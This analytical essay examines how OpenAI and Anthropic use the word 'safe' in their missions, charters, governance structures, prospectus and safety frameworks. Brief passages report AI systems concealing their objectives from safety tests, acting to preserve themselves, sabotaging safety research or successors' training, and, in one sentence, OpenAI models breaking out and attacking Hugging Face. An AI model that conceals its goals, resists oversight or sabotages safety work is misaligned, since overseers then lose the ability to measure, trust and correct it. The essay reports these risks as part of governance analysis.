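OpenAI later amended the certificate, and by April 2025 its purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted it in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice dates this mission to 2015, but the original certificate does not support that date. The department's summary of the mission contains the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Safety is a means in that summary, and "safe" describes how the developer works more than what the system is like. Under the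 bylaws in the 2017 file, the directors voted on amendments, and OpenAI had three directors at that point: Musk, Sam Altman and Christopher Clark.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses "safe" or "safety" eight times, but not in the sentence that states the mission. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it will attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. It also commits to "the research required to make AGI safe", where "safe" must refer to a property of the system, though it is unclear whether that property is being harmless, being controllable or doing what its makers intend. "Safety precautions" and "safety-conscious" refer to the developer's conduct. When OpenAI predicts that "safety and security concerns" will lead it to publish less, it presumably means that people could misuse the research. The Charter hardly addresses harm to individual users, which is understandable because ChatGPT was more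 than four years away.

The word "safe" carried the most legal weight in the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the agreement's mission as "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". This mission, including safety, took priority over profit. Read literally, though, the wording commits the company to ensuring that a safe AGI is developed, but not that every AGI it develops is safe.

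### The mission line in the tax returns

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission on OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. Eight of the nine returns include "safe" or "safely" in the mission. In the first five, OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI, and in the return for 2021 it planned to build it itself. The next year it added the word "safely", making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, OpenAI kept only one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and dropped both the safety wording and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

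*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, brought the change to a wide audience. The article lists six different wordings, which makes five changes, not the six in its headline. Willison also finds five, in the returns for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. The word "safe" was in all eight earlier returns, but "safely" was in only two, not in all of them as Gioino writes.

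In its announcement of the restructuring, quoted by Gioino, OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It said the words and the approach had changed "to serve the same goal". This is a fair account of the move from "digital intelligence" to AGI, which OpenAI had already made in the Charter. It doesn't explain why OpenAI's tax returns then kept mentioning safety for another six years, or why the return that became public in November 2025, just after the restructuring, did not.

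Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He warns that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in November 2026, a year after the restructuring, states in its heading on safety that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission".

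That is true of the tax return, but the return has very little effect on OpenAI's legal duties. The best evidence is the company's agreement with the California Attorney General, which defines OpenAI's mission as the one "currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate and does not mention the tax return. A director who ignored safety in 2023 could not have been sued for breaching the word "safely" in the tax return, so the word's removal gives directors no new defence.

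Willison argues that the line has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can consult it when reviewing a tax exemption. But under federal tax rules, the exemption depends on whether a charity's founding documents limit it to charitable purposes and whether its activities serve them, and a one-line description doesn't settle either point. The return has a separate question about significant changes to the governing documents. The IRS might have asked why if OpenAI had replaced its mission with a plainly commercial one, but it has no obvious reason to care whether a charity's mission of benefiting humanity includes the word "safely."

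So the deletion is mainly evidence about how OpenAI wants to describe itself, but it is somewhat ambiguous. The new line almost exactly matches the certificate and the Charter, so a lawyer preparing for a restructuring might have made the same edit for consistency. However, a lawyer who cared about how it looked would probably have left the word in.

Ebrahim's point about accountability applies more strongly to the certificates. OpenAI's for-profit directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, but its main clause doesn't mention safety. They therefore have to decide for themselves how much danger is compatible with benefiting all of humanity.

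### The 2025 certificate and the 2026 principles

OpenAI had a good opportunity to explain what it means for AGI to be safe when it created OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that now runs its business. While the terms were still under discussion, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged the company to do so in the new certificate of incorporation, which would have made the explanation public and hard to withdraw. OpenAI instead copied the nonprofit's mission into Article III. The certificate also has a separate rule for "safety and security issues", but there "safety" only identifies a type of decision and doesn't indicate which way the directors should decide.

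The mission in the new certificate is harder to change than a line on a tax return. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend Article III, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents, though this doesn't give the attorney general a veto. The notice rule does not mention changes to the nonprofit's own certificate, but the two missions are supposed to be identical under the same agreement, so changing only one would conflict with it.

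On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published five principles under Altman's name: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety is not one of the five, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses "safe" once and "safety" twice, all under resilience. Altman writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that society has to deal with each new level of AI as it arrives. He adds that this is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, because it also needs "to make safe systems and continue to do great work on technical alignment". Since he lists alignment separately, "safe" presumably means something other than aligned here.

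Counting uses of "safe" somewhat understates Altman's attention to harm, because he describes it more fully under empowerment, without using the word. He writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to prevent catastrophic harm, minimise "local harms" and avoid "corrosive societal effects". The Charter is narrower, mentioning little beyond uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". In uncertain cases, Altman favours erring on the side of caution and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, but he doesn't say how much evidence is enough. He also presents the balance between empowerment and resilience as adjustable. He writes that OpenAI might in future "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which suggests it may not be doing so now.

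In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that fear "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its current strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from what happens.

OpenAI can be much more concrete about danger when it is asking for laws. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the heading of safety. It wanted a federal agency to test the most capable models and to watch for AI that improves itself. In a separate section on young people, it asked for age checks, parental controls and independent audits. These proposals cover catastrophe, security and harm to users, and they include checks by people outside the company. None of this is in OpenAI's mission, and the policy agenda is not binding.

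OpenAI now has two sets of principles. In its June agenda, OpenAI says the five new principles guide its work and does not mention the Charter. But under its agreement with California, the Charter still counts as the company's principles. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not say whether adopting the new principles was such a change. The two texts mostly don't conflict. The main exception is a Charter commitment with no equivalent in the new principles.

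### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Companies very rarely promise to help a competitor win, and this promise is usually called the stop-and-assist commitment.

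"Value-aligned" is the hardest part to check. OpenAI might mean that the other project shares OpenAI's values, or humanity's, or that the project's AI would have good values. Whichever it is, a company that wanted to avoid its commitment could nearly always find some difference in values between itself and a rival.

"Safety-conscious" is easier to judge because it describes conduct. An outsider could check whether the rival has published a safety framework, lets others test its models before release, and has ever delayed a product because of the results. People could still reasonably disagree about whether a company does enough. OpenAI itself might have struggled to qualify after its models broke out and attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

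The time limit, which looks like the most precise part, specifies a probability and a period, so a forecaster could give an answer today. But the forecast would depend on what counts as AGI and on research that rivals keep secret. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a separate definition for their contract. It would also be hard to show afterwards that OpenAI had got the forecast wrong. If its board put a rival's chances at 45 percent and the rival succeeded a year later, the board might have been dishonest or just unlucky.

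There is a further problem with applying the trigger to one project at a time. Suppose three careful rivals each have a 40 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.784, or about 78 percent

The race would then be very close to its end, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about, yet no single rival would have reached the even chance that triggers the commitment. The chances are not actually independent, since the companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff, but the problem remains whenever several companies are close together.

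The rival also has to get close "before we do". If two companies each had a better-than-even chance, OpenAI could avoid the commitment by believing that it was slightly ahead. This situation has become plausible. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If he was right about his own company, a strong competitor was probably within two years of AGI as well.

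The charter is also fairly vague about what OpenAI would have to do. "Stop competing" might mean only that OpenAI stops training new models, or it might also mean withdrawing ChatGPT. "Start assisting" might mean lending researchers or handing over computing power. Outsiders could see at least some of this, because they would notice if OpenAI stopped releasing models. But the other project would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object if two leading companies agreed not to compete.

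The loose wording has a reasonable defence. In 2018 nobody knew who the rivals would be or what a nearly finished AGI would look like, and a rigid rule might have forced OpenAI to help the wrong project. It makes sense to help only a careful rival, but the commitment leaves OpenAI free to race a reckless project that is in the lead, which is probably the most dangerous kind of race.

The stop-and-assist commitment once had more legal support than it does now. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Those agreements covered the whole Charter, including stop-and-assist, but OpenAI did not write the Charter into the 2025 certificate. Directors who wanted to honour the commitment today could ignore its cost to stockholders only if they decided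 it was a safety issue. Otherwise they would have to weigh that cost, which could be nearly the whole value of the company. The Charter lists the commitment under the heading "Long-term safety", which supports treating it as a safety issue.

OpenAI has said little about the commitment since 2018. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This keeps the idea of not racing but omits the trigger and narrows the assistance to safety work. The Charter still mattered to officials two years later, when a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got" in a Financial Times interview that Not For Private Gain quotes.

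The five principles of 2026 do not include the promise to step aside for a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That may well be the company's position, but it has not said so, and the Charter containing the commitment was still on its website in September 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given almost no indication of how it regards the commitment. The group wants the company to address this in its first annual report on its mission, which had not appeared by then.

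The closest replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader in one way, because it would apply regardless of who was ahead or how careful they were. But it doesn't specify what would trigger the cooperation, and it has OpenAI continuing its own work afterward, whereas the Charter allows for the possibility that someone else might finish building AGI.

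### Ensuring and building

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. OpenAI says in its Charter that it will consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Greg Brockman, its president, has said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" and that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world.

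Critics dwell on the difference because it can require OpenAI to act against its business interests. Almost anything that raised money or sped up research would advance a mission to build AGI, but a nonprofit whose mission is to make sure that AGI turns out well may have to slow down, give up profits or let a competitor win. Not For Private Gain used this argument in April 2025 to oppose the restructuring, saying that no amount of money would advance the nonprofit's purpose as much as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

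OpenAI has its own reasons to emphasise a goal separate from its methods. It has changed from a research charity to a capped-profit business to a public benefit corporation, and each time it could say that only the means had changed. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) complained that a petition from civic groups contained "serious misconceptions about OpenAI’s charitable focus" and stressed that the nonprofit would stay in control. A mission to ensure a good outcome is broad enough to include selling subscriptions, building data centres and giving grants for medical research.

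OpenAI has not always kept to the distinction between "ensure" and "build". In its tax returns for 2021 to 2023, its stated mission was "to build" general-purpose AI. When it deleted "safely" from the next return, it also changed "build" back to "ensure". By the critics' own reasoning, this much-criticised edit made the mission statement more accurate in one important respect. Not For Private Gain reports that the company still sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. In the 2026 principles, Altman gives the company's goal as getting "truly general AI" to as many people as it can, which assumes that OpenAI will have such an AI to distribute.

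A mission to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity covers some of what the word "safe" would. An AGI that killed everyone would benefit nobody, and a board that accepted a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe could hardly claim to have ensured anything. But the same mission can also be an argument for racing. If the directors believe that a less careful company will build AGI with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe if OpenAI stops, they could conclude that the mission obliges them to build it first and accept the smaller risk. People at every leading AI company can reason this way about the others.

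The stop-and-assist clause is the only passage in these texts where OpenAI describes when it would leave building AGI to someone else. If the company no longer intends to follow it, the directors will have no guidance on when to stop beyond the word "ensure".

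## Anthropic's legal purpose and what its prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's legal purpose gives its directors less room than OpenAI's does to leave building powerful AI to others. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its certificate of incorporation from that year committed it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, according to the Delaware copies that Willison quotes. Its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, now states the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

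OpenAI could in theory fulfil its mission by helping a rival. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI itself, so directors who wanted to stop altogether would have to argue that stopping was the responsible way to develop it. That argument has some merit, since a responsible drug company abandons drugs that fail their trials. But the directors would find it easier to justify delaying development than ending it.

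### A promise about conduct

The word "safe" is in neither version of the clause. "Responsible" describes the developer, so checking the promise means looking at what Anthropic does more than at what Claude is like. One advantage is that outsiders can do this before any disaster, by asking whether the company ran the tests it had planned, published the results, and held back a model that did badly. American regulators similarly shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because its operators were asleep, without waiting for an accident.

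But those regulators had rules about what operators must do, and the purpose clause has none. Courts often fill such a gap by comparing a defendant with others in the same trade, as when they ask what a competent doctor would have done. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they are racing each other. If they all cut their testing in half, each could truthfully say it was as careful as the rest.

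Judges have sometimes rejected that excuse. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A critic of Anthropic could make the same argument by naming a cheap, effective precaution that the company had skipped. Such a precaution would be easier to name for model theft than for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about which precautions work.

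The rest of the clause is about results, but "long-term" makes them very hard to check. The word does cover extinction, which would end all benefit, but it also allows directors to defend a harmful product by citing gains that nobody can measure while those directors are still on the board.

### Who decides what is responsible

If a new Claude model gave worrying results in testing and a delay would cost Anthropic several billion dollars, the executives would first decide whether releasing it was responsible. The seven-seat board could overrule them. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes only the directors' ordinary balancing duty, without a safety exception like OpenAI's. Courts would rarely second-guess how the directors struck that balance.

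A lot therefore depends on who chooses the directors. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9 percent of the general stockholder vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote | No |
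| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Filling one of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats freely, which is not a majority.

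The trustees cannot block a model themselves. According to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise and can replace their directors. Those directors owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, so the trust can choose people who care about safety but cannot order them to put it first.

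The trust also receives advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the company must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. This notice is valuable because selling control of a dangerous system is one of the few decisions that replacing directors afterwards could not reverse.

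Vacancies can weaken the trust's majority. When loops described the board in early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the certificate then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie. So for several months the trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but its appointees did not hold a majority of the votes. The trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the vacancy.

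The founders control the other three seats. Their single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

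Ordinary investors could decide in one situation. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among the Class A holders. A serious disagreement about safety is the kind of question that might divide the founders, and the decision would then go to people who bought the stock mainly to make money.

Employees' Class E shares carry votes on a few matters specified in the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses these votes. This keeps rivals from collecting votes in Anthropic, but it also takes votes away from people who leave for another lab because they have lost confidence in Anthropic.

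### Changing or overruling the trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors need both accountability and the right incentives when their decisions have consequences far beyond the company. A majority of Anthropic's board answers to trustees who, unlike an ordinary company's shareholders, do not profit from a release. The trustees choose their own successors, so an investor cannot gain control of the trust by buying shares. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

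The structure also makes Anthropic hard to take over. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, sees a public benefit charter as a way to avoid the pressure Twitter's directors faced to accept a high offer. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer on grounds other than price. A hostile buyer would also lose a general vote against the founders, even after buying every other voting share.

Critics doubted from the start that the trust could act against the wishes of Anthropic's stockholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown otherwise. The company's certificate of incorporation partly resolved the question. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the version it examined had one way to change the trust's provisions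 that required 85 percent of the company's general voting power, and another that required large majorities of particular classes of investor. The LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* adds that 75 percent of the board also had to agree. On a board of five that meant four votes, so any two directors could have blocked a change.

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, a power the magazine called a "kill switch". By October 2026 loops could find nothing in the certificate that let stockholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not yet public. Anthropic published that agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its prospectus.

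Insiders now seem to hold most of the power to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who covers AI, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders already have a majority of the general vote, so the need for employees' consent appears to be the trust's extra protection.

The strength of that protection depends on the employees. Many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they know more about its models than any outside investor. But most have a lot of money in its stock, and they would be judging their own bosses' proposal. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him.

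Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim, and the beneficiary of that aim is humanity. Its agreement instead lets the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings, enforce it. AI Lab Watch at first suspected a loophole, then heard from an independent adviser that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. That eases the concern about stockholders meddling, but it gives no recourse to a member of the public who thinks the trustees are too passive.

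The trust may be more likely to fail through passivity. It could originally elect one of five directors, and later three as time passed or the company raised money. Observers complained in 2024 that it had left both trustee seats and its board seats empty. One of the five trustee seats was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Mowshowitz also thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank, one once chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. They may be excellent judges of a chief executive's character, but if the board told them that a model's test results were acceptable, they would probably need outside advice to disagree.

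The trust is therefore much better protected against investors than against the founders. This may suit the mission for now, because the founders have talked about AI risk for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The trust would matter most if they changed their minds about that risk, but they would then also have a reason to overrule it. Once enough founders leave, their share disappears and the trust becomes the most powerful single party in the company.

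### What Anthropic told investors about danger

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October filing are about risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It adds that autonomous systems might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", either because their goals are wrong or because they are trying to preserve themselves. The filing also covers cyberattacks, biological misuse and the concentration of power and wealth.

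Anthropic reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This is the most important admission for anyone trying to check the word "responsible", because a company can hardly show that it released a model responsibly if it cannot tell whether the model was hiding something. A responsible developer would arguably slow down as its measurements became less reliable, but the purpose clause does not settle whether responsibility requires this.

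The problem grows as Anthropic uses Claude to develop later versions of Claude. Its models write much of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. A misaligned model might then help create the tests meant to detect misalignment in its successors.

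Yet Anthropic also presents this automation as necessary for its business. Mowshowitz reads its core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Directors who slowed the automation for safety would be giving up what the company has told investors it needs to compete.

In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic added that, by its own estimates, it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This disclosure is more useful than the general warnings because readers can look up the definition and later ask whether Anthropic did what the policy requires. The rest of the amendment mostly updated the company's finances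 and left the governance structure unchanged.

Anthropic also tells investors that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to demand evidence of safety, set conditions and charge careless companies more. Without such an insurer, a possible outside judge of safety is missing, and victims would bear most of the loss. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it capped the industry's liability and added public money to what private insurers would cover.

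Readers disagree about how frank these warnings are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. They seem to be making different comparisons. Any mention of human extinction is startling in a prospectus, but the language is mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

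Risk factors are also weak evidence of what a company intends. Disclosing risks protects a company from investors' legal claims, so Anthropic has good reason to list every danger it can think of, whether or not it plans to do much about them. A statement of what it would give up for safety would be more informative.

Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that its directors must weigh other interests against theirs, so they cannot complain that it promised to maximise profit. Mowshowitz titles one part of his reading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he thinks the company understates its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but considers the other ideas in a set called "Pacing the Frontier" worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part. There is a fair argument for this, since a careful company that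 slows down alone may fall behind a careless one, but it makes the costliest precautions depend on Anthropic's competitors.

The filing includes one example of a principle that could hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay or avoid buying.

### Pressure from the market and from suppliers

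Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had sold them at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the end of the next day the price was $88.91.

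A falling share price cannot remove Anthropic's directors, but the company still has to satisfy the businesses that supply and finance it. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale alongside the public one. Most of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as control over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's article on the exhibits. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

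Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, over roughly two decades. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was about $17 billion. At that rate the commitments come to around 13 years of revenue:

895 ÷ (17 × 4) ≈ 13

Anthropic is counting on rapid growth to pay these bills. A long pause in releasing models would threaten that growth, and the company would owe the same amount regardless of how its voting rights are arranged.

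A short pause is another matter. About $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales. If the bills stayed at that level, the new money alone would cover them for about 20 months:

117 ÷ 70.7 × 12 ≈ 20

For now, the share sale has probably made it easier for Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model, because its directors could not credibly say that a three-month delay would ruin the company.

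### Measuring the benefit

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. ABC News carried the report on November 13, six days before trading began. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition, including from open-source Chinese models, would lead American companies to reconsider their guardrails. She also worried about an echo chamber in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity.

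The report quotes only a few specialists, but Delaware's reporting rule, which lets the board set the standards, supports them on the main point. Kreps's worry about sincerity is harder to answer with a governance structure. The trust is a check on directors tempted by money, but a much weaker one on directors who honestly believe that releasing the next model is the most responsible thing they can do, particularly if the trustees picked them because they share the mission.

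Anthropic says its structure will protect its mission from financial interests. In its filings, it also says it aims to "help bring humanity safely into an era" in which AI has enormous influence. "Safely" describes humanity's passage through the whole period, so Anthropic could fail because of another company's model, or succeed despite serious mistakes of its own. Its progress would be very difficult to judge at any given moment.

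The public benefits that are easy to measure are charitable ones. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price these were worth about $70 billion:

846.8 million × $83 ≈ $70.3 billion

Anyone can count those shares and eventually see where the money goes. The commitment is large and real, but a company could give away far more and still release an unsafe model.

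Going public may still help outsiders measure Anthropic's public benefit. While the company was private, only a limited group of investors and employees had a right to the public benefit report that Delaware requires every two years. Now anyone who buys a share has that right, so the report's contents will probably become public soon. To make "responsible" checkable, the board could list in the report the safety tests the company planned for each model, the tests it actually ran, and the releases it delayed because of the results.

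## Safety frameworks: where companies set measurable limits

AI companies come closest to defining "safe" operationally in their safety frameworks, the published policies that specify which safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous abilities. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Unlike the companies' mission statements and certificates of incorporation, these frameworks contain thresholds, tests and consequences.

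Safety frameworks are also much easier to change than a certificate. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides on changes after hearing from an internal safety group. Stockholders don't vote on these changes. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

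### From a danger to a release decision

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons are a good example of how a framework works:

1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. It currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
2. It sets thresholds of ability. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known germs, or do all the laboratory work itself once connected to the equipment.
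3. It tests the model, using a version that hardly ever refuses. Automated tests cover each stage from the first idea to the release of the germ. High scores can lead to slower checks, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.
4. It chooses safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users or restricting access, and writes a report on how well they work.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can reverse the decision.

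Capability thresholds give AI companies a measurable proxy for harm, roughly as core damage does for nuclear regulators. Testers can find out whether a model could help to build a weapon, even though nobody can count the victims of a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up a release, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it.

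### How much harm is severe

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies to put general numbers on the harm it wants to prevent. It defines "severe harm" as the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would fall below that threshold. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and it handles smaller harms under other policies. It no longer tracks political persuasion in the framework, partly because the risk doesn't fit this definition.

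These numbers describe the size of a harm but not its likelihood. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without giving a probability it would accept, whereas American nuclear regulators published limits on how often accidents should happen. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch thought the 2025 version was clearer than the one before, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

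Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it means the words in their ordinary sense and does not adopt any statute's definition. Its one rough yardstick, in a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, from which countries have reported about 7 million deaths.

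Google gives no number for "severe" harm. In April 2026 it added a lower tier for abilities that could lead to "significant" harm, which it doesn't define either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the institute GovAI, welcomes the extra tier because it brings in safeguards earlier. But the post points out that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the two tiers differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". So two Google employees could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about which tier it belongs in.

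The frameworks answer the five questions as follows:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which harm? | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Threats to existence or to global systems | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
| What measure? | Tests of ability, plus judgment | Tests of ability and behaviour, plus judgment | Tests of ability, plus judgment |
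| What threshold? | High and Critical, mostly in words | Four thresholds, mostly in words | Critical and lower "tracked" levels, in words |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate; the SSC can reverse | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the LTBT | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
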